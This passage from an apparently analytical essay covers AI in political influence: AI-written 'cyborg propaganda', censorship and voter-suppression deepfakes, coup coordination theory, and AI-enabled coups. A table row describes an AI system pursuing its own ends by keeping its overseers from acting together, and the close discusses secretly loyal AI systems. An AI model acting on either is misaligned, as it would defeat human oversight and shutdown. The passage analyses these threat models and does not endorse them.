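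An organizer could go further and have AI write what supporters post. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this *cyborg propaganda*, meaning that many real people post, from their own accounts, messages that an AI has written to carry out a central plan. They describe it as a cycle:

1. An organizer, perhaps with an AI that monitors social media, decides on a message, such as opposition to a tax bill.
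2. An AI writes a different post for each supporter, based on that person's background, past posts and way of writing.
3. An app notifies the supporters, who can edit the post or just tap to publish it. They may earn points or money for doing so.
4. The AI tracks which posts do well, and the organizer adjusts the next message.

The app may also ask supporters about the politics of their friends and neighbors and match the answers with voter records to find new recruits.

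Each part of this is technically easy for current AI, but it is less clear whether anyone has put all the parts together. Kunst and colleagues say that the system is already in use, but their description combines features of several products, and some of their evidence is promotional. For instance, the company Greenfly advertises that its customers can "synchronize an army of advocates". The three main political cases differ a lot in what they show.

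| Case | Documented | Claimed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Act.IL, a pro-Israel app | It gave volunteers online tasks and was active until 2022. The Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed it in 2019. | It began before current language models, so it shows central coordination but not AI writing in each user's style. |
| GoLaxy, a Chinese company | Leaked files, which two research groups reviewed, describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content. | The files are the company's own account. Kunst and colleagues treat campaigns against Hong Kong protesters and in Taiwan's 2024 election as documented, but don't describe volunteers posting from their own accounts. |
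| LogiVote, an Israeli company | A journalist found it marketing AI-written comments for supporters to post, and confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. | It isn't clear how many supporters posted the comments, or whether the comments had any effect. |

LogiVote comes closest to the full cycle. According to The Catch's *How AI, Disinformation Distorts News and Politics*, it promoted a tool that looks for negative posts about a politician and gives supporters, or "digital fighters," a reply to copy and paste. Rory White of *Canada's National Observer*, the journalist who investigated LogiVote, also co-wrote *Puppets or partners?*, so that paper doesn't independently confirm his reporting.

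### Pooled influence or hidden direction

Kunst and colleagues set out a case for these apps before arguing against them. Ordinary people have little chance of being heard online over advertisers and influencers. If local residents oppose a company's plans, an app can get them all to speak at once, much as a union does for workers. It can help people who find it hard to put their views in writing. Under a repressive government, it could publish thousands of critical messages at the same moment, so that nobody has to go first and the police can't easily punish everyone. Supporters can also refuse to post or change the wording, so they aren't necessarily just following orders.

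The case against the apps is that readers think many people are speaking independently, when one organizer has chosen the message and the timing. Supporters lend the message their names and their friends' trust but put little thought into it.

In a petition, many people also endorse a text that somebody else wrote, but few people find that deceptive, because everyone can see how it works. Cyborg propaganda is in effect a petition made to look like several hundred separate letters. The number of supporters is genuine, unlike in a bot campaign, but readers will overestimate how much effort each supporter made and how independently they reached their view.

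They may also overestimate how common the view is. In the hill town, 3,000 of the 10,000 adults want the government gone. If 1% of each side normally comments online, readers see 30 comments against the government and 70 from everyone else. If an app gets 300 of the government's opponents to post and the other side has no app, the split becomes 300 to 70. A view that 30% of the adults hold then accounts for 81% of the comments, although every commenter is a real resident who means it.

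But the 300 posts are also useful and mostly accurate news for discontented residents. They show that at least 300 neighbors are willing to criticize the government under their own names, which may make a protest look safer. Whether the app misleads people therefore depends partly on what they infer from the posts. They will go wrong if they use the posts to estimate majority opinion, but they may get a more accurate idea of whether they would be protesting alone.

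Kunst and colleagues conclude that the empowering version is possible but that the design of commercial apps prevents it. They set four conditions for it: poor groups can use the technology on similar terms to rich ones, supporters can see who is behind a message and who pays for it, supporters can make real changes to the message, and the operator is publicly accountable. The second and fourth seem the most important, since disclosure would remove most of the deception and regulators could require it. The first is harder to judge, because money helps recruit supporters, but Kunst and colleagues also say that AI has made these systems cheap to build, which should help small groups too.

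No published experiment seems to have tested whether such an app gets more supporters to post, or whether their friends respond. The petition studies make it fairly plausible that more supporters would post, because posting is quick and AI was best at moving people who already agreed. But people can lose friends or a job over a post under their own name, which isn't a risk when they sign a petition in a survey. The friends' response is harder to predict. Outvote's users contacted people who knew them, and a friend who recognizes that an app wrote the message may treat it like any other campaign text.

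Such an app also gives its operator a list of people who are willing to act, and perhaps a record of their friends' political views. A campaign can use the list to gather a crowd in a square, but in the hill town the police could also use it to decide whom to visit the night before the crowd gathers.

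## Keeping people from acting

When the police visit someone the night before a march, they only need to keep her at home, not change her mind about the government. Demobilization has an advantage over most other kinds of influence because most people usually do nothing anyway. The table sorts the main methods by the term they change in the formula pB − C + D.

| Method | Example | Main effect | What AI could add |
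|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threatening marchers with arrest | Raises C a lot | Cheap monitoring of faces and messages |
| Obstacles | Blocking a website, canceling buses | Raises C a little | Fast deletion of posts, chatbots that avoid a subject |
| Distraction | Posting cheerful news during a riot | Keeps p low, because people don't see others gathering | Almost unlimited content |
| False information about procedure | Giving the wrong election day | Often none: the person decides to act and fails | Convincing voices and news bulletins |
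| Harassment | Abusing a journalist until she stops writing | Raises C for a few important people | Fake sexual images, abuse written for one target |
| Futility and doubt | Claiming that the count is rigged | Lowers p, B or D | Plausible fakes, and an excuse to dismiss real evidence |

### Fear and friction

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say, friction means making information slow or expensive to get, and flooding means burying it under other material. The government uses fear mostly against journalists, activists and people with large followings. Ordinary users rarely face punishment, and friction is usually enough to deter them.

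The "Great Firewall", for example, blocks many foreign websites, but anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN). Surveys found that only 3–5% of urban residents used one. Among people who knew they could get around the firewall but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few said they were afraid.

Friction also causes less anger than fear does, because people often don't notice it. Only about half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed. When people do notice, friction can backfire. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studied China's sudden block of Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Roberts believes people in mainland China downloaded millions of VPNs to keep using Instagram, which also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

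Frightening people can backfire too. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) found that prominent Saudis criticized the government less online after it imprisoned them, but their followers criticized it more. In several experiments, hard propaganda reduced people's stated willingness to protest, and it may frighten people without creating martyrs.

A government that only had enough staff to watch its best-known critics can now have a model read everyone's messages, which could make ordinary people afraid to act too. The best evidence so far is about cameras. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study doesn't show whether people stayed at home for fear of being recognized or the police used the cameras to stop protests early.

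AI can also add friction. Chinese search engines already leave out some results, as Roberts describes in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020). Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss many political subjects, and someone who gets a vague answer may not realize there was more to find.

### What Chinese censors delete

The best-known evidence that a government cares more about action than about opinions comes from posts that Chinese censors deleted. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software copied many posts before censors could delete them, and repeated checks showed that about 13% later disappeared.

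The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 bursts, or sudden, large increases in posts about a subject. When the event was a protest or something else that might bring people together, the share of posts that censors deleted was 27 percentage points higher on average than at other times. The share was 1 point lower in bursts about government policy and 4 points lower in bursts about other news.

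Chinese censors deleted posts supporting the government about as often as posts criticizing it. They deleted about 80% of both kinds when the posts were about three events, including protests in Inner Mongolia and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, but only about 10% when they were about three policy subjects, including corruption and the one-child policy. One of the most heavily censored events was a nonpolitical rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, set off by a rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation.

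In the hill town, censors like these would let residents call the governor a crook but delete posts telling them when to meet. Residents would then expect a smaller crowd, so p would stay low and C would stay high.

The government may tolerate less criticism than these numbers suggest. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) reanalyzed the data and pointed out that some of the surviving criticism came from periods when officials had asked for public comments on a policy. King and colleagues also couldn't see posts that people had decided not to write or that automatic filters had blocked. They measured what the censors did, but not whether it prevented any protests.

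In 2011, people did most of this work by hand. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors, who usually took less than a day to delete a post. Writers got past keyword filters with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the word "harmonious" in the official slogan "harmonious society". Current language models can understand such puns and judge in seconds what a post is about. Suppose 100 people see a post with the time and place of a march in its first hour, and the total doubles every hour after that. If a censor takes six hours to delete the post, 3,200 people will have seen it, compared with at most 100 if a model deletes it within the first hour.

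### Changing the subject

Governments can also add posts of their own. China's "50-cent party" consists of people who post for the government while posing as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied 43,757 of these posts from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. About 80% were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with anyone, although most observers had thought that the 50-cent party argued with the government's critics. Government offices wrote nearly all of the posts. The researchers estimate that officials across China produce about 448 million such posts a year.

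The posts came in bursts, some just after unrest. Within hours of flagging riots in Xinjiang, the district reported creating hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the government wants to distract people when they might otherwise gather.

This explanation fits the Xinjiang burst well, but others are possible for some of the rest. The largest burst, with more than 18,000 posts about martyrs and veterans, came at a spring festival for honoring the dead. The researchers note that this festival has often been a time of protest, but people would post tributes then anyway. Officials who had to report their work to a propaganda office may also have found cheerful posts easy and safe to write. Cheerleading made up a lower share, 51%, of everything the district's known accounts had posted on the social network Weibo, though argument still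 made up only 6%.

The study doesn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone. More than half of the posts with a known location were comments on government websites, which don't seem like the best place to find potential protesters.

People, not bots, wrote these posts. If an AI could write them for a hundredth of a cent each, a year's worth for all of China would cost about $45,000. But the number of cheerful posts probably didn't limit the campaign, since someone who has just heard about a riot is unlikely to read a tribute to martyrs instead, however many there are. AI may be more useful for making distractions that people enjoy, such as funny videos or invented celebrity scandals.

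### Lies about how to vote

False information about procedure can stop people from voting without changing any term in the formula. People who have decided to vote but think the election is on Wednesday will turn up a day late. Other lies do change a term, so voters who think their candidate has dropped out will set p to zero.

Before the 2016 US election, Douglass Mackey, who had a large pro-Trump following on Twitter, posted fake ads for Hillary Clinton's campaign that told people to vote by text message. The Justice Department said that texts had come from at least 4,900 phone numbers, but nobody knows how many of the senders thought they had voted. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because there was too little evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

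The best-known AI case came two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024. Thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call, and Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

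The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) soon ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. The defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of every charge.

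Biden won the primary easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. The call may still have kept some people at home, but no study seems to have measured this. A fake with a more direct message appeared in Ireland in October 2025, a few days before the presidential election. In it, a fake television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote.

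The cases reported from the 2026 US midterms are less clear. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI warned about cloned voices and phony voter registration pages, but that the scammers wanted money and personal data. The scams could still keep people from voting if someone who "registers" on a fake page never registers on a real one. The Immigrant Magazine's *Election Disinformation 2026* (2026) reports experts' fears that misleading messages would discourage eligible immigrants from voting, but this was a warning, not a documented case.

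Voters can't rely on a chatbot to check a suspicious recording. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. Popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

### Russia's effort to discourage Black voters

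In 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian propaganda operation, posed as Black activists on Facebook and Instagram. Kim (2018), in *Russian Groups Interfered in Elections with Sophisticated Digital Campaign Strategies*, examined 3,519 of its ads and found that voter suppression was among its main tactics. In a separate analysis of ads that targeted non-white users, Kim (2018) suggests that the IRA first used non-political ads, such as one from mid-October about the world's largest afro, to find and recruit people. On November 3, an ad told people to vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. Another ad said that no one represented Black people and told them, "Don't go to vote." This last ad attacks B by trying to make people stop caring whether Clinton beats Donald Trump, without asking them to like him.

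The best-known study of the IRA's effects, by Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on the accounts they followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. The study found no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

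Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) object in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* that Eady's team inferred what people had seen from whom they followed. A bigger limitation here is that strong Republicans on Twitter were not the people the IRA was trying to keep at home. Eady's study is good evidence that the Twitter campaign didn't win many votes for Trump, but it provides little evidence about whether posts on Facebook and Instagram discouraged Black people from voting.

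### How much can ads reduce turnout?

Kim and colleagues used an app to record the online ads shown to about 13,500 consenting Americans during the six weeks before the 2016 election. They identified 59,771 suppression ads, all from groups that hadn't reported their campaign activity to the authorities. Non-white people in battleground states received the most suppression ads if they lived in counties where minorities were the majority. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. People who had seen the ads were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than people who hadn't, after the data were weighted so that the two groups matched on 35 characteristics.

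Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection can't explain this because people don't choose which ads they see, but advertisers choose whom to target. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the groups went after "weaker links", such as Democrats who disliked their candidate or distrusted politicians. Such people are less likely to vote even without seeing an ad, and the 35 characteristics may not fully capture their disaffection. The researchers also defined suppression broadly, counting ads for third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate shown to that candidate's own side, as well as calls for a boycott and outright deception.

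Some of the publicity about the study went further than the evidence. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that turnout was 14.2% lower among non-white voters who saw the ads in minority-majority counties of battleground states. But that figure compares them with white voters in other kinds of counties and states who didn't see the ads, so it includes every other difference between the two groups. Barncard writes in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that such messages can keep millions of people from voting. If the ads lower turnout by 1.86 percentage points, they would have to reach about 108 million people to prevent two million votes.

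Even a close state would have been hard to flip. Clinton lost Wisconsin by just under 23,000 votes. To lower her total by that many, ads with this effect would have had to reach about 1.2 million of her potential supporters there, compared with the roughly 1.4 million people who voted for her.

The best randomized evidence comes from the 2020 election. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states, showing the people it targeted an average of 754 ads each. It left a random group of voters out of the campaign, and *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout between the two groups.

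| Group | Effect on turnout (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| People leaning toward Biden | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| People leaning toward Trump | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The difference between the two groups of leaners is statistically significant, though only just. The drop among Trump leaners could easily be chance by itself. If it is real, it was expensive. The campaign cost $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, so keeping one Trump leaner at home cost

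$4.46 / 0.003 ≈ $1,500

It also isn't clear that this would count as demobilization. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the ads may have made Trump leaners think less of Trump, which would be persuasion, or may only have made them less enthusiastic.

They conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have decided the 2016 election through turnout. At Acronym's prices, that money would have paid for the same campaign for about 34,000 people. The comparison is imperfect because the IRA also published free posts that, by Facebook's estimate, may have reached 126 million people. Acronym's ads also criticized a candidate, without urging anyone to boycott the election or giving false information about how to vote. But *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reviews earlier experiments with social media ads and reports that they also mostly found no effect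 on turnout.

The randomized result deserves more weight than the 1.86 points, so the effect of ordinary ads is probably a fraction of a point. Conversations with AI could have a larger effect. Tappin and colleagues found that such conversations greatly increased petition signing, and a chatbot might be just as good at giving a lukewarm supporter reasons not to act. No published experiment seems to have tested this on real voting, and such a test would be hard to run ethically.

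### Harassment

Harassment can keep far more people from acting than it targets. If an organizer who would have brought 300 people to a protest gives up after a month of abuse, her opponents have kept 300 people at home without contacting them. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to make such abuse cheaper and to adapt it to the target's responses. The target may have left public life before anyone works out that the outrage is artificial. This is a projection, and no campaign on that scale has come to light.

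Fake sexual images are the best-documented form of AI harassment so far. In 2018, after the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub campaigned for justice for a murdered child, someone circulated a pornographic video with her face on it. Ayyub later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of such images on websites that host them. The images depicted 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

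Not everyone withdraws. A fake sexual video of the Northern Irish politician Cara Hunter spread in the weeks before a 2022 election, but she stayed in the race and won by 14 votes.

Surveys suggest that withdrawal after online abuse is common. In a UNESCO survey published in 2021, 73% of the women journalists who answered had experienced online violence. Thirty percent of the women said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. In a 2025 UN Women survey of women activists, journalists and human rights defenders, nearly one in four reported abuse that involved AI, such as deepfakes. Neither survey used a random sample, and women who had experienced abuse may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also don't show whether abuse that involves AI makes people more likely to withdraw than older kinds of abuse do.

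Governments have also used AI to intimidate critics abroad. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep records of a campaign against dissidents. In one case, the operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident living in the United States that his statements had broken the law. The deception relied more on impersonating officials than on AI, which seems to have helped mainly with record-keeping.

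### Cynicism and the liar's dividend

Someone who thinks the count is rigged will put p, the chance that their vote decides the election, at zero, and someone who thinks all politicians are equally corrupt will do the same with B, the benefit of their preferred candidate winning. A propagandist can discourage voting this way without convincing people of any particular story.

Some evidence links distrust of elections to lower turnout, but the relationship is weak. After the 2020 US election, social media users who promoted claims that it had been stolen were slightly less likely to vote in Georgia's Senate runoffs, while those who argued against the claims were slightly more likely to. These are only correlations, but if the claims did reduce turnout, they hurt the side spreading them.

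AI also makes it easier to dismiss real evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend*. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly call a genuine recording fake. In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a picture of a crowd at a Detroit airport, though thousands of people had been there and many journalists had seen them. Such claims can affect whether people act together, as well as a politician's reputation. If people in the hill town can't trust a picture of a full square, they lose one of the best ways to learn that their neighbors have turned out.

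Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. When they saw it on video, the denial had no clear effect.

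The data come from before realistic AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now. The experiments also measured support for the politician, so they are evidence about persuasion, not about whether people who are unsure what to believe become less likely to vote or protest. Doubt could even have the opposite effect if it makes people angry at whoever they think is lying to them.

### Measuring what didn't happen

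Low turnout doesn't show why people stayed away. If only fifty people turn up for a march, the police may have frightened the others, a fake message may have told them that the organizers had called it off, or they may never have meant to come. Surveys don't help much, because people who stayed at home may not know why, and after elections many non-voters say that they voted.

Black turnout in US presidential elections fell from about 67% in 2012 to about 60% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau. Although a successful Russian campaign would have lowered turnout, the drop is very weak evidence that the campaign worked, because Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot and several states had made it harder to vote.

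Investigators may not see the messages either. Only the people an advertiser selects see a targeted ad, so Kim and colleagues needed an app on thousands of people's devices. Private conversations with a chatbot are even harder to observe. OpenAI's ban on demobilization also doesn't cover models that people run themselves.

Even a randomized experiment needs a huge number of people to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when turnout is t, each group needs about

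n = 15.7 × t(1 − t) / d²

people. If turnout is 50% and a campaign reduces it by 0.3 points, that comes to about 436,000 people in each group. Aggarwal and colleagues had nearly two million participants and could still reliably detect only an overall effect of about a third of a point or more. In a state with three million potential voters, a campaign could keep 6,000 of them at home, or 0.2%, and an experiment of that size would probably miss it.

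## Who could gain power, and how

Whose cooperation a person needs to gain power determines which kinds of influence are useful to them and how much AI can help. Keeping 6,000 voters at home can decide a close election, but a colonel who wants to seize the capital needs a few dozen officers to either send their troops or keep them in barracks.

| Actor | Whose cooperation it needs | What matters most | Whom AI seems to favor | Basis |
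|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent ruler | Security forces, officials, and citizens who stay at home | Demobilization, backed by displays of strength | The ruler, especially one who controls the police and the main AI services | Some evidence on surveillance and censorship, little on AI propaganda |
| Coup plotter | Officers who command troops | Officers' beliefs about which side the others will join | Unclear now, but the plotter if machines replace soldiers | Evidence on past coups, scenarios about AI |
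| Opposition movement | Many citizens, and some soldiers or officials who refuse orders | Common knowledge of its support, and mobilization | The ruler in repressive countries, unclear elsewhere | Evidence on social media and petitions, none on AI and protest turnout |
| AI system pursuing its own ends | People who run it, supply it or could shut it down | Keeping those people from acting together | The system, unless others use AI to monitor it | Scenario |

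### Why officers join coups

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), including seven in Ghana that he investigated through hundreds of hours of interviews. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats coups as coordination problems. Other writers had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side they expected to win because they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers.

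Suppose ten commanders have to choose between a coup and the government. Ending up on the winning side is worth 10 to each of them, and ending up on the losing side is worth 0. Siding with whomever they prefer is worth another 2, win or lose. If q is the chance that the coup wins, a commander who prefers the government will join the coup only if

10q > 10(1 − q) + 2

which means q has to be above 0.6. A commander who prefers the plotters will join if q is above 0.4.

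Suppose eight of the ten prefer the government and two prefer the coup. Whichever side they prefer, all ten stay loyal if they think the coup has a 30% chance of success, and all ten join if they think it has a 70% chance. If a plotter turned the eight against the government but they still thought the coup had a 30% chance, none of them would join.

The commanders' estimates of q depend on what they expect from each other. Suppose each commander assumes that the side with most of the other nine will win, and thinks that each of the nine will join the coup with probability s, independently of the rest. Then q is the chance that at least five of the nine join:

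q = Σ C(9, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

When s is 0.4, q is 0.27 and everyone stays loyal, but when s is 0.6, q is 0.73 and everyone joins. If three commanders appear on television beside the plotter, only two of the remaining six need to join, so q rises to 0.77 even if s is still 0.4.

This is why Singh thinks plotters should use a broadcast to say "We've already won," as a *New York Times* article quoted by the Kellogg Institute reports, rather than to explain their cause. In April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó instead called for an uprising in a dawn video on Twitter. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh points out that a viral tweet might reach 2% of the population over five days, while everyone in the military hears a broadcast at the same time. Officers also had good reason not to follow Guaidó on Twitter, since military intelligence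 might notice. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says the soldiers standing behind Guaidó were of low rank, so they were poor evidence that any commander had joined.

### How good is the theory?

Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes partly to their ability to convince other officers that the outcome is settled. But generals also command more troops, so the same pattern would appear if force decided coups. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz questions another of Singh's cases, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers, but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging.

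Orbach objects that Singh relies too heavily on Ghana and gives too little weight to ideology. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt, which collapsed within days. Singh's theory can explain part of this, because an officer who knows that everyone else will obey the emperor also knows who will win. But the order ended the revolt only because so many officers already believed in the emperor's divine authority. Such beliefs can determine which side looks certain to win before anyone makes a broadcast.

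Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is a harder case. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and announced they were in charge, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country over an iPhone video call, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh answers in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters have to shut down the stations they aren't using. That has become much harder with so many channels. Healy (2016), in *Facetiming the Coup*, points out that Spain's King Juan Carlos also needed television to stop a coup in 1981. So the evidence supports Singh's general point that officers watch each other, but holding one station isn't enough to win, and it's not clearly necessary.

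### Could a faked broadcast do the job?

A real broadcast from the state television station shows that the plotters got past its guards and that nobody has managed to remove them. It also reaches officers at the same moment, and each knows the others are seeing it. A fake video on social media has neither advantage, since making one takes only a computer and officers can't tell who else has seen it.

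The evidence doesn't support the common claim that a deepfake led to a coup attempt in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When the government released a New Year's address in which he looked stiff and barely blinked, a political rival called it a deepfake. For *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), Mother Jones consulted a forensics expert, who thought something looked wrong, and a detection company, which thought the video was real, but neither was certain. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown that the video was a deepfake, and Bongo's appearance was most likely due to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

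A week later, soldiers seized the state broadcaster. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reports them as saying that the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule. They could have made that complaint about his health even if they thought the video was genuine. Their leader was a 26-year-old lieutenant from a previously unknown group, according to the Egmont Institute. AFP's *Gabon foils coup attempt, with ailing president out of country* (2019) reports that security forces stormed the building, captured him and killed two of his men, ending the attempt the same day. In August 2023, officers again announced a coup on television, but this time the head of the Republican Guard led it, and Bongo lost power. That coup also followed a disputed election, so the leader's rank wasn't the only difference.

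In the French case, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated news video in December 2025 that falsely reported that a colonel had taken power in Paris. It got more than 12 million views. heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that it fooled a foreign head of state, and Facebook refused President Emmanuel Macron's request to remove it. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) reports that the teenager eventually deleted it himself, and that he told AFP he had mainly wanted to make money and had earned seven euros. There is no report of any French military unit having moved. But this is a weak test of what a fake can do, because no plotters were waiting to use the confusion and people in Paris could see for themselves that there was no coup.

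A fake broadcast could be more dangerous as part of a real coup. Plotters who already hold a station could fake the support of three generals who never agreed to join, which would raise q from 0.27 to 0.77 in the ten-commander example. The generals would deny it, but with phone networks down, their denials might take several hours to arrive, and coups are often over by then. Hackers could also reach everyone at the same time by putting a fake on every channel. No one has reported either of these happening yet.

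AI could also make it harder for a ruler to save himself. If Erdoğan made the same video call today, the plotters could claim he was dead and the call was fake. Bongo's opponents said something similar about a video that was probably real. But officers who know about deepfakes will also be more suspicious of the plotters' generals. Which effect is larger may depend on which side has people the officers already trust and can reach by phone or in person.

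The best evidence that false claims can decide a coup comes from the Soviet Union in August 1991. Orbach summarizes Singh's finding that the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side falsely claimed that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became unsure whether their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament. The false claims worked without deepfakes, by discouraging a few leaders.

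### Rulers and the movements against them

An incumbent can usually stay in power without much enthusiasm, as long as soldiers obey, officials turn up to work and most other people stay at home. AI also strengthens advantages that rulers have, such as police records to search and companies they can pressure. Facial recognition in China seems to have reduced unrest, and language models can delete calls to protest before many people see them.

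The benefit of AI-made praise is less certain. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup, and fake videos have since shown Beyoncé and Pope Leo XIV admiring him. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) describes them as part of a vast campaign, though HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* found signs that seven such fakes came from outside Africa. In January 2026, a resident of the capital told AFP (2026) that the earlier fervor had faded. The videos may have made Traoré popular abroad, but no study shows that they made his officers less likely to overthrow him.

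Some people who worry that AI could concentrate power think that protecting the flow of information would help prevent this. They point out that coup plotters try to seize the broadcaster. Vanessa Boese and colleagues also found that freedom of expression and civil society usually suffer first when democracies decline, although other scholars find a different order. Proponents argue that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader would also struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for taking away the public's power. The leader could still ignore public opinion or make a deal with powerful companies, but, on this view, a well-informed public should have seen this coming and organized against it.

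That last step is the weakest. People can understand their interests and still stay at home, as in the hill town, because they don't expect each other to act. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. Plotters seize stations in failed coups as well as successful ones, so the seizures show that plotters think control of information matters, but not how often it decides the outcome. Still, the argument seems right about elected leaders who want to dismantle a democracy, since they need many votes before they can safely ignore voters.

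An opposition movement needs many people to act, often including some of the government's own people. After Guaidó's attempt failed, Singh told GZERO Media that Guaidó had to get people into the streets and show that the military was divided. A large crowd can influence officers who never intended to join it. If each commander doubts that the others will fire on 50,000 people, backing the government looks riskier.

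AI can help a movement recruit, judging by the petition experiments, and it could help people find out how many others would march. But the movement has to convince thousands of people that its support is real, while the government only has to make them unsure. Governments that control the police, the networks and the chatbots will therefore probably gain more from AI than their opponents. In freer countries, either side could gain more. VK increased protest in Russia when the government had little warning, so a movement that adopts a new technology first may have a temporary advantage.

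### What if rulers need fewer people?

All of these actors need influence because they need people. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that if AI systems can do these people's jobs, a small group could seize power without them. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others rely on, or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is very good at things like designing weapons and hacking.

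If machines that obey only the president replace six of the ten commanders' units, the president has a majority before anyone chooses a side. The other four commanders then have strong reason to join, and nobody has to make the outcome look inevitable. If the machines' loyalty is secret, the commanders may not know they have a choice until the outcome is settled.

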